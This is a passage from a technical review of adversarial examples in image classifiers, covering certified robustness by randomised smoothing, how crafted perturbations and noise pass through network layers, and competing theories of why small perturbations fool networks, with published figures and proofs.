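| ImageNet, Laplace (2019 method) | yes | 42.8% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 10.4% |

Without noise in training, smoothing gives a certified accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten classes. It only works if the base classifier can label noisy images, so training on noise is far more useful for smoothing than as a defence on its own.

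An ℓ1 radius gives much less protection than an ℓ2 radius of the same size against changes spread over many pixels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sutton and colleagues, perturbations along the gradient had an ℓ1 norm about 33 times their ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ1 radius of 1 would cover them only up to an ℓ2 length of about 0.03.

#### How many samples it takes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. The number of samples limits the certified radius even if every noisy copy receives the same label. The table assumes this best case, with 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5.

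| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods of this kind are inefficient in high dimensions. The chance that noise of fixed length causes a flip falls exponentially with the input dimension, so they conclude that reliable detection or defence based on sampling would need exponentially large computation.

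Randomised smoothing keeps σ fixed instead, so the length of the noise grows in proportion to √d, and for a flat boundary the chance of a flip does not depend on d. Certification also does not require finding a misclassified copy. The table above contains none, and their absence establishes the radius.

Certification requires many more samples when the radius is many times σ. Guaranteeing a radius of 5σ requires showing that fewer than three noisy copies in ten million would get a different label. This takes about 24 million samples per image, even if all of them get the same label. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing by replacing part of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network.

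A larger σ increases the radius without requiring more samples, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In ImageNet experiments by Ford and colleagues, accuracy on noisy test images fell from 73.9% at σ = 0.1 to 54.0% at σ = 0.8, even though each network had trained on noise up to the strength used in its test. The objection from Sutton and colleagues is much stronger against using short random perturbations to look for an ordinary network's nearby errors. In their own ImageNet tests, such perturbations rarely exposed those errors.

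## How noise and crafted perturbations pass through convolutional layers

Inside a trained network, a crafted perturbation tends to grow from layer to layer relative to the image's signal, while random noise tends to shrink. This happens because each layer amplifies a few directions strongly and most directions weakly. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the strong directions, but most of the noise falls in the weak ones.

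### How a layer stretches different directions

A layer turns a small change δ in its input into a change of about Jδ in its output. Here J denotes the layer's Jacobian (not the loss), which is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a convolution without its ReLU, J contains the filter weights, repeated for each filter position.

Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular in the output. The factor by which it stretches each of these directions is a singular value. Call them τ₁, τ₂ and so on, starting with the largest. A crafted perturbation of length L can lie entirely along the first direction and come out with length τ₁L. Gaussian noise has a component of typical size σ along every direction, so the mean squared length of its output is

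σ²(τ₁² + τ₂² + …) = σ²‖J‖²_F,

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries.

Suppose the noise also has length L, so that σ = L/√d for a layer with d inputs. The crafted perturbation then comes out longer than the noise by a factor of

τ₁√d / ‖J‖_F = √(d / stable rank),

where the stable rank is ‖J‖²_F/τ₁², roughly the number of directions in which the layer is strong. If all d singular values are equal, the stable rank is d and the attacker gains nothing by choosing a direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the stable rank is small and the gain is large.

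For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs, ten singular values of 3 and 990 of 0.3 has a stable rank of about 20. It triples the length of a crafted perturbation but shrinks noise to 42% of its original length, so the crafted perturbation comes out about seven times as long as noise that started at the same length.

The strong directions, those with large singular values, also carry the image. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) show in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that a layer is least sensitive to noise when its usual input lies along these directions. If the usual input to the 1,000-input layer does, noise that starts at 10% of the input's length ends at 1.4% of the output's. A crafted perturbation that starts at 10% and lies along the same directions stays at 10%. An attacker can therefore exploit the same concentration in strong directions that makes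 the layer tolerate noise.

Compressing a network can increase this concentration. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few singular values or neurons dominate. Concentrating a fixed Frobenius norm in fewer singular values raises τ₁ but leaves the average response to noise unchanged. In one example, a perturbation grew enough inside a low-rank network to change its predicted label, while one with the same budget did not change an ordinary network's label. Compressible networks kept this weakness even when trained on crafted perturbations.

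### An averaging filter

A k×k averaging filter has k² weights, each equal to 1/k². If each pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise partly cancels in the average, leaving a variance of k² × σ²/k⁴ = σ²/k² and a standard deviation of σ/k. An attacker who matches the signs of the weights raises every pixel by ε, which raises the average by the full ε. When ε = σ, the attacker's change to the average is three times the standard deviation of the averaged noise for a 3×3 filter, and seven times for a 7×7 filter.

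For a filter with any weights w, noise produces an output with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, while the best signed perturbation produces an output of ε‖w‖₁. This is the same comparison as the one between FGSM and random signs, applied to a single patch of the image.

The attacker has to match the filter's signs at many overlapping positions at once. Raising every pixel works everywhere for an averaging filter, but it has no effect on an edge filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) because those weights add up to zero. The best pattern for that edge filter repeats two raised pixels followed by two lowered ones. This pattern changes the output by 2ε in magnitude at every position, while noise typically changes it by √2·σ.

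That pattern is a wave with a period of four pixels. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and the edges of the image are ignored, a convolution scales each wave without mixing it with other frequencies. Szegedy and colleagues used this to calculate the largest singular value of a convolutional layer. They took the Fourier transform of every filter, which gives its response to a wave of each frequency, and found the frequency and mix of input channels with the strongest combined response.

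A single convolutional layer can amplify a crafted perturbation only a limited amount more than random noise, because each output depends on few inputs. With 3×3 filters over three colours, each output depends on 27 values, so a crafted perturbation can come out at most √27 ≈ 5.2 times as long as typical noise of the same initial length. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ratio at the final scores is √3,072 ≈ 55. Most of the difference therefore has to develop in later layers, where each number depends on a wider patch of the image.

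### Stacking, pooling and ReLU

Averaging again reduces noise further, but less so if the patches overlap. Neighbouring outputs of a 3×3 filter share most of their inputs, so their noise is no longer independent and cancels less in the next layer. The table compares filters that move one pixel at a time with filters whose patches do not overlap, as in average pooling.

| Number of 3×3 averaging layers | Noise, overlapping patches | Noise, separate patches | Uniform change of ε |
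|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333σ | 0.333σ | ε |
| 2 | 0.235σ | 0.111σ | ε |
| 3 | 0.193σ | 0.037σ | ε |

Max pooling cancels less of the noise than average pooling. Over a 2×2 block of equal values, average pooling halves the noise's standard deviation, σ, while max pooling leaves about 70% of it. Max pooling also raises the mean by about 1.03σ, since it picks the largest of the four noisy values. If one value is well above the other three, max pooling passes its noise through unchanged.

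ReLU acts as a switch on each unit. In Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, the Jacobian of a whole network is the product

J = WₙΦₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁ … Φ₁W₁,

where each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The same matrices apply to noise and crafted perturbations as long as neither switches any units. Szegedy and colleagues point out that ReLU and max pooling never lengthen a perturbation. (For max pooling, this requires blocks that do not overlap, since one input could otherwise appear in several outputs.)

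Noise strong enough to switch ReLU units on or off can also change their mean output. In *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem calculated the exact mean output of two linear layers with a ReLU between them. If a unit's input is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the mean to σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ. Averaging nine such units with independent noise reduces the random part of the output to about 0.19σ but leaves the mean unchanged. Strong noise can therefore shift later layers in a consistent direction, which a linear calculation would miss.

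They also derived a formula for the variance, assuming that the inputs to the ReLU average zero. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, the measured variances of the scores for the digits 0 to 8 were 37% to 62% of the predicted values.

### Why multiplying the layers' norms says little

If every layer stretched a perturbation by its largest singular value, the total stretch would be the product of those values. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, they obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product is about 790,000, excluding AlexNet's normalisation layers.

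A perturbation can grow this much only if each layer's strongest output direction is the next layer's strongest input direction. These directions nearly match in the three-input network at (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The largest singular values of its first and second layers are 2.62 and 1.41, so the bound is 3.71, and the gradient's length is 3.64. In a deep network, the directions may match much less closely, and ReLU can switch off some of the strongest ones.

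*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a calculated bound of 2,510 for another trained copy of AlexNet, but the largest stretch in a sample of inputs was 0.00732, about 340,000 times smaller. For GoogLeNet, the bound was about 2 × 10¹⁴ times the largest measured stretch. A sample is unlikely to contain the worst direction, so the true maximum could be well above the measured one. Szegedy and colleagues conclude that a small bound rules out nearby errors, but a large one does not show that they exist.

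Iterated attacks search for the strong directions of the whole network, so an attacker does not need the bound. Roth and colleagues compare these attacks to the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. The method starts with a random direction, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. In the 1,000-input example, one round raises the share of a random direction's squared length that lies in the ten strong directions from 1% to 99%.

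Projected gradient descent (PGD) alternates forward and backward passes. Roth and colleagues proved that it becomes the power method in a limiting case, when it maximises the change in the network's scores, takes very large steps before each projection and stays where the network is linear. In their experiments, crafted perturbations aligned with the dominant singular vectors of the network's Jacobian.

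### Measurements inside trained networks

Arora and colleagues tracked noise through a VGG-19 network that labelled 92.45% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and measured the relative change at each later layer,

‖new output − original output‖₂ / ‖original output‖₂.

They repeated this with the noise entering at different layers, and its effect relative to the signal fell rapidly as it moved up the network. The noise did not necessarily become smaller in absolute terms.

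How much the noise shrinks depends on training as well as architecture. Arora and colleagues measured the ratio of each layer's response to its usual input to its response to noise of the same length. This ratio was much higher in the trained VGG-19 than in one with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up. They also trained two AlexNets on CIFAR-10, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels. Both fitted their training images perfectly, but the ratio was higher in the network trained on correct labels.

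Crafted perturbations show the opposite trend. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured the relative change at each layer of Inception v3, using the ℓ1 norm and averaging over 30 ImageNet photographs. They altered the photographs with four iterations of FGSM and a budget of 16 brightness levels. The relative change grew through the network and ended far above that of Gaussian noise. They do not report how strong the noise was, so their results do not establish how large the gap is for perturbations of equal length.

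*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compared crafted perturbations with noise that had the same statistics. On VGG-16, the crafted perturbations changed the layers' average behaviour more than the noise did, and the changes were generally larger in deeper layers.

Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser to restore the original pixel values. It provides a stronger test of whether size or direction matters.

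| Images given to Inception v3 | Average pixel difference from the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 76.7% |
| Unaltered, then denoised | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| Attacked, budget of 16 | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Attacked, then denoised | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The denoised images in the second and fourth rows are almost equally far from the originals, but the network labels most of those in the second row correctly and most of those in the fourth wrongly. The denoiser's own mistakes did little harm, while what remained of the attack grew again in the later layers. A second denoiser, trained to restore the network's scores instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though it left the images further from the originals than the attack had. The attacks took no account of either denoiser, so these results don't show that a denoiser can withstand an attacker who knows about it.

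### The frequency account

Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies make up the fine detail. Convolutions respond to some frequencies more strongly than others, so one popular explanation for why crafted perturbations succeed is that they consist of fine detail that networks use and people overlook.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how sensitive networks are to individual frequencies. They added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 length (4 for CIFAR-10, 15.7 for ImageNet) to each colour channel, with a random sign, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. Ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves of length 15.7 reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 30%, and some of length 24 reduced it to below 10%,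 although people could still recognise the pictures.

Sine-wave perturbations are made without gradients, yet their regular pattern can match the same convolutional filter at every position. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it puts very little into any one wave.

Fine detail contains information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies, and the networks reached over 50% accuracy using patterns almost invisible to people. Training on images with added noise or crafted perturbations made CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

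Measurements of crafted perturbations do not support the simple version of this explanation. Yin and colleagues attacked every test image with PGD and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For an ordinary network, these perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They contained more fine detail than photographs do, but so does Gaussian noise, which also has a flat spectrum. Frequency content alone therefore cannot explain why crafted perturbations change the label and noise does not. For a network trained on crafted perturbations, the perturbations that succeeded were mostly low-frequency, like photographs.

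Removing high frequencies does not stop gradient-based attacks, so high frequencies are not the whole problem. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a network that discards part of the frequency range inside every convolution. It withstood Gaussian noise but not gradient-based attacks. They also tried compressing the frequencies of the input image. With perturbations of length 0.4, accuracy was as high as 50% when the attacker ignored the compression, but fell to zero when the attacker computed gradients through it.

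When attackers ignored the defence, frequency compression worked no better than other ways of disturbing the image. Reducing the number of colour levels, using a low-rank approximation, and adding uniform or Gaussian noise each restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, the same as frequency compression. The size of the disturbance mattered more than its type. These attacks left images close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance of the right size could push them back across it.

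Average frequency content does not fully predict how well a network handles even ordinary image corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this sensitivity using the Fourier transform of the input gradient and found that it depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

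### Networks without convolution

High dimension alone explains the √d contrast at the final scores. For the difference between two class scores, the whole network's Jacobian has a single row, the gradient g, and therefore a stable rank of 1. In this linear approximation, a crafted perturbation has √d times the effect of typical noise of the same length, whatever the architecture. Architecture and training can still change the length of g, and therefore the distance to the decision boundary.

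Szegedy and colleagues observed the contrast between noise and crafted perturbations in networks with no convolutional layers. The table shows their results on MNIST training images. The crafted perturbations were just large enough, on average, to make the network misclassify every image. Their size is measured as the root mean square change per pixel.

| Network | Error on original images | Size of crafted perturbation | Error at σ = 0.1 | Error at σ = 0.3 |
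|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, strongest weight penalty | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with a linear classifier | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the two networks with two hidden layers, noise more than four times as large as the crafted perturbation caused errors on 5% of images or fewer. The linear models make more errors under noise. At σ = 0.3, the error rate of the weakly penalised one more than doubles, although that noise is nearly five times as large as its crafted perturbations. The error rate of the strongly penalised one barely rises, because it was already high without noise. (The figures for σ = 0.1 are slightly lower than the ordinary error rates, perhaps because they come from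 a different sample of images.)

It is less clear whether convolution makes networks more fragile. Lyu and colleagues found that perturbations hurt a convolutional maxout network more than a fully connected one, and linked this to the larger norms of AlexNet's convolutional layers. But single-layer norms are a poor basis for comparing architectures, because doubling all the weights and biases in one ReLU layer and halving the weights in the next changes both norms without changing the network's output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist even for most convolutional networks with random weights.

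Convolution affects which perturbations work because a layer applies the same filters at every position. A pattern that excites a filter in one place can excite it across the whole image, which is why a single repeating wave can cause so many errors.

Vision transformers are also vulnerable to perturbations made on a convolutional network. In transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, ViT and Swin misclassified more than 90% of the images that the OPS attack had perturbed this way. But those tests did not measure how a perturbation grows inside a transformer.

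The singular-value account does not depend on convolution, and researchers now apply it to other models. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews work linking large singular values and large Jacobians to vulnerability in neural networks. It adds that singular values near zero can also matter, because they suppress the gradients that an attacker needs. Restoring those gradients makes attacks stronger, so a network can seem robust because of its near-zero singular values while remaining vulnerable along directions with large ones.

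## Why crafted perturbations can be so small

Geometry explains why noise has to be far longer than a crafted perturbation to change a label, but not why the crafted perturbation can be too faint to see. If the nearest boundary were 20 away from every ImageNet photograph, the ratio of their lengths would be the same, but the crafted perturbation would visibly change the image, shifting a typical pixel value by 13 brightness steps. The panda photograph that Ford and colleagues tested had an error at a distance of 0.024, which corresponds to a typical change of about a sixtieth of a step.

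Near an image, the distance to the boundary is roughly

r ≈ (lead of the top score over its closest rival) / (ℓ2 length of that lead's gradient).

Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the lead and the length of the gradient by ten, so r stays the same. To explain why perturbations can be so small, we therefore have to explain why a network's gradients are so long compared with its leads.

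### Linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in 2014. For a linear score w·x with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the signed perturbation ε·sign(w) changes the score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the score changes by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 5.9 for an ImageNet image. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples, and that deep networks have them because these networks behave too linearly.

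In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the score also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, w·x and the attacker's change to it grow together, and their ratio stays the same. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation that fooled it on 99% of the digits had a length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Per pixel, that is 0.16 and 0.155, so the change was almost equally visible at both sizes, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

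They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels, with random values in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which takes a perturbation of length 35 and produces an image that people would also place between the classes.

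Both sides are right about different classifiers. For a linear score with no constant term, the distance to the boundary as a share of the image's length is

r / ‖x‖ = |w·x| / (‖w‖‖x‖) = |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. If the weights have no relation to the image, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, and the relative distance shrinks as images get larger. If the weights follow a pattern in the image, as they do when someone merely enlarges the digits, the cosine does not depend on d. High dimension allows the weights to be nearly at right angles to every image, but it does not force them to be.

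Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also object, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, that linearity cannot explain why iterated attacks do so much better than FGSM. This objection matters most at large budgets. In the Inception v3 tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the results of one-step and iterated attacks were far apart at 16 brightness steps but fairly close at 2. The smallest perturbations are shorter still, so a roughly linear model can describe them even if it fails for larger ones.

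### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form pockets so small that test images never land in them, but so numerous that one lies near every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are infinitely rare among the real numbers but arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin reply that this doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange classification rule.

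In their own account, the images occupy only a thin region of the input space. The decision boundary has to separate the classes within that region, but it also extends into the surrounding space, where training does little to constrain its angle. If the boundary lies almost parallel to the region, it can separate the classes correctly and still be very close to all the images.

In an example with two inputs, x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + kx₂ is almost perfect for any moderate k, but the distance from the point (1, 0) to its decision boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which shrinks as k grows.

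| k | Typical variation in the score due to x₂ | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

With k = 100, the classifier almost never errs, because x₂ would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to cancel x₁. An attacker can set x₂ to that value. With only two inputs, random noise would often cross the tilted boundary too, but Tanay and Griffin note that it rarely would in high dimensions.

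They measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. On the digits, the weights of their support vector machine look like an average 3 minus an average 7. They say the same of the logistic regression model attacked by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had seen no connection between the pattern and 3s or 7s. By this measure, neither model was strongly tilted, which would explain why both needed large perturbations. Weaker regularisation, meaning a smaller penalty on large weights, allowed more tilt and made their classifier easier to attack.

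Szegedy and colleagues' results with linear models fit this account. Compared with the weakest weight penalty, the strongest more than doubled the size of the perturbation needed to fool the model, although it also roughly tripled the error rate on the training images. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations that fooled ordinary networks contained more fine detail than photographs do. This fits too, because photographs vary little at high frequencies.

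The mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers, so the explanation is still informal for deep networks. It also cannot explain every adversarial example. Salvatore and colleagues point to earlier work that found some within the set of realistic images, and in the two-spheres problem PGD found errors without leaving the sphere that held the data.

### Gradients that grow with the image

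Tilting describes where a long gradient might point, but it doesn't explain the gradient's length. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace that length to how programmers set a network's weights before training. Programmers usually draw the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals don't explode or die out as they pass through the layers.

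Consider one unit connected to all d pixel values. Its weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so an attacker who moves every value by ε in the best direction changes the output by about

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate grows in proportion to d, the number of input values, because they did not allow for smaller weights in larger models. Even after correcting for this, changing each value by one brightness step has seven times as much effect for an ImageNet image as for a CIFAR-10 image.

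Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for untrained ReLU networks with any number of layers, fully connected or convolutional. The number of paths from a pixel to the output depends on the architecture, but the random weights shrink by exactly enough to compensate, so the ℓ2 length of each score's gradient does not depend on d. Larger images are longer vectors, so a perturbation of constant length becomes fainter relative to the image as d grows. The proof does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the formula predicts.

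To see whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to up to 256×256 by copying pixels, then trained a similar convolutional network at each size. The copied pixels add no information, and accuracy stayed the same, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient and the networks' vulnerability both grew in proportion to √d. Training on PGD examples reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

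The outcome for the enlarged digits was the opposite, probably because the convolutional network's weights were less constrained than the support vector machine's. Regularisation led the support vector machine to learn a stretched copy of its old weights. Ordinary training does not push a convolutional network to ignore differences between neighbouring copies of a pixel. Those differences are always zero in its training images, but an attacker can make them nonzero.

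As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients may return to something like their values before training. They found that vulnerability followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, whatever the training method, for changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range. This is good evidence that vulnerability to such small changes depends on the gradient's length, but it does not explain why training fails to shorten the gradient on new images.

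#### The same pictures at different resolutions

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge an image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures, to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400. They trained 192 networks, each on images of one size, and searched for the smallest mean squared change per pixel value that would fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

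For the most robust network at each size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 on food pictures and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures, where the task was to name the generator. The most robust network was not always the same one, so these factors partly reflect differences between networks. The table instead follows individual convolutional networks without defences, and converts the published squared changes into ℓ2 lengths.

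| Task and network | Fall in squared change per value, 64×64 to 400×400 | ℓ2 length at 64×64 | ℓ2 length at 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, MobileNet | 28 times | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food, ResNet-50 | 8 times | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, EfficientNet | 14 times | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Image generator, MobileNet | 92 times | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Image generator, ResNet-50 | 132 times | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Image generator, EfficientNet | 8 times | 0.28 | 0.60 |

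The larger images have 39 times as many values, so a perturbation of constant length would have an average squared change per value 39 times smaller. The measured lengths rise for four of the networks and fall for two, but all stay within a factor of about 2.3 of constant. This roughly supports the theory, since the images got six times longer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of their content, because a larger photograph also has more detail for a network to use. The copied pixels add no detail, so they are better evidence that the number of inputs matters by itself.

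Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that high-dimensional data make adversarial examples inevitable for every classifier. Theorems supporting this explanation assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. The team estimated the volume of a box around each class as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. If the classes were spread out, λ would stay near zero. For the seed photographs it averaged 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96, so the classes occupy a tiny share of the space. With values like these, a leading theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable for these classes.

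The exact values of λ are doubtful because the team had to make dozens of altered copies of each picture to have enough data. But the direction of the result is clear, and it removes the argument that small perturbations are unavoidable for any classifier of photographs. The result does not establish that a robust classifier exists, because that would also require the classes to be far enough apart.

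### Networks with random weights

If gradients are already long before training, untrained networks should have adversarial examples. A series of papers has proved that they do, starting with fully connected networks. Daniely and Shacham gave the first proof in 2020, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri removed most of the restriction on width in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, and later work removed the rest.

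Bartlett and colleagues begin with the linear case. The output of a ReLU network without constant terms is exactly ∇f(x)·x, the inner product of its gradient and its input. With random weights, the gradient points in a random direction, so the output is typically only about ‖∇f‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the gradient's length gives a distance to the boundary of about ‖x‖/√d, provided the gradient stays nearly the same over that distance. Most of the proof shows that the gradient does stay nearly the same. They also proved that the result fails for extremely deep networks, whose output is almost constant and so does not change sign nearby.

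Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they use the same random weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for them too, including those with ReLUs. The proof applies the same rotation to the channel values at every position and shows that a slight rotation is usually enough to change the output's sign. It doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation. Its bound on the perturbation's size also depends on the number of channels per position, and with only three colour channels the bound is larger than the norm of the image.

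#### One gradient step on a random convolutional network

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) analyzes a network with several convolutional layers with random weights, followed by a final layer that combines everything into one number, whose sign is the label. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the sign with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step does not grow with the number of input values, d. The length of the image, ‖x‖, is about √d when most values are not close to zero, so the step is of order ‖x‖/√d.

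The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability.

1. **The output is small.** Its magnitude is at most some constant a, because the final layer adds up many terms with random signs and most of them cancel.
2. **The gradient is large.** Its length at the image is at least some constant C. The proof follows random vectors of signs through the layers and shows that they do not shrink too much.
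3. **The gradient is stable.** Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C of the image, it differs from its value at the image by at most C/3.

The second and third lemmas together keep the gradient's length above 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it for a length of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

That is more than a, so the output must change sign. For instance, if a = 1 and C = 0.5, the attacker travels a distance of 4 and the gradient never drops below a third, so the output moves by at least 1.33.

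The third lemma takes the most work to prove. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. The first measures the largest entries of the gradient, and it tends to zero as the image grows because no single value has much influence. The second depends on how much the convolutions can stretch a vector, and the third on how much the slopes of the nonlinearities change. Both stay bounded. To bound the stretching, the proof splits the input into waves, as Szegedy and colleagues did for trained filters, and treats each frequency separately.

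No perturbation much shorter than ‖x‖/√d would work against a random linear function, so the theorem's distance is close to the smallest one could hope to prove. But the theorem does not cover the networks in earlier experiments. It requires a fixed number of layers and nonlinearities that are smooth, which ReLU is not, although the researchers expect a similar proof to work for ReLU. The number of channels cannot grow much between layers, but most image networks expand three colour channels to dozens in their first layer. The input must also have a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, so a photograph's three channels are probably too few.

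The theorem's greatest limitation is that it assumes random weights. Such a network's labels are meaningless, so we would expect them to change easily. The theorem matters for trained networks only if this distance stays near its starting value during training. DeepFool's average perturbations, from the earlier comparison of attacks, allow a rough check of whether it does.

| Trained network and images | Perturbation as a share of the image's length | 1/√d |
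|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 3.6% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 0.26% |

On photographs, the trained networks are about as easy to fool as a random linear function would be. Only the digit classifier is much harder to fool. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because the percentages depend on how each network rescales its pixels and on how many classes it has. Still, the agreement suggests that ordinary training makes networks accurate without moving their decision boundaries much farther from photographs than random weights would put them.

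### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

Training may also keep gradients large. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain faint but genuinely predictive patterns, which it calls non-robust features. A network trained only for accuracy will use any such pattern, and an attacker can reverse the pattern with a small perturbation.

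Their main experiment tests whether crafted perturbations contain information about real classes:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a new label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Craft a small perturbation that makes the network give the new label.
4. Store the altered picture with the new label. To a person, it is a dog that someone has mislabelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

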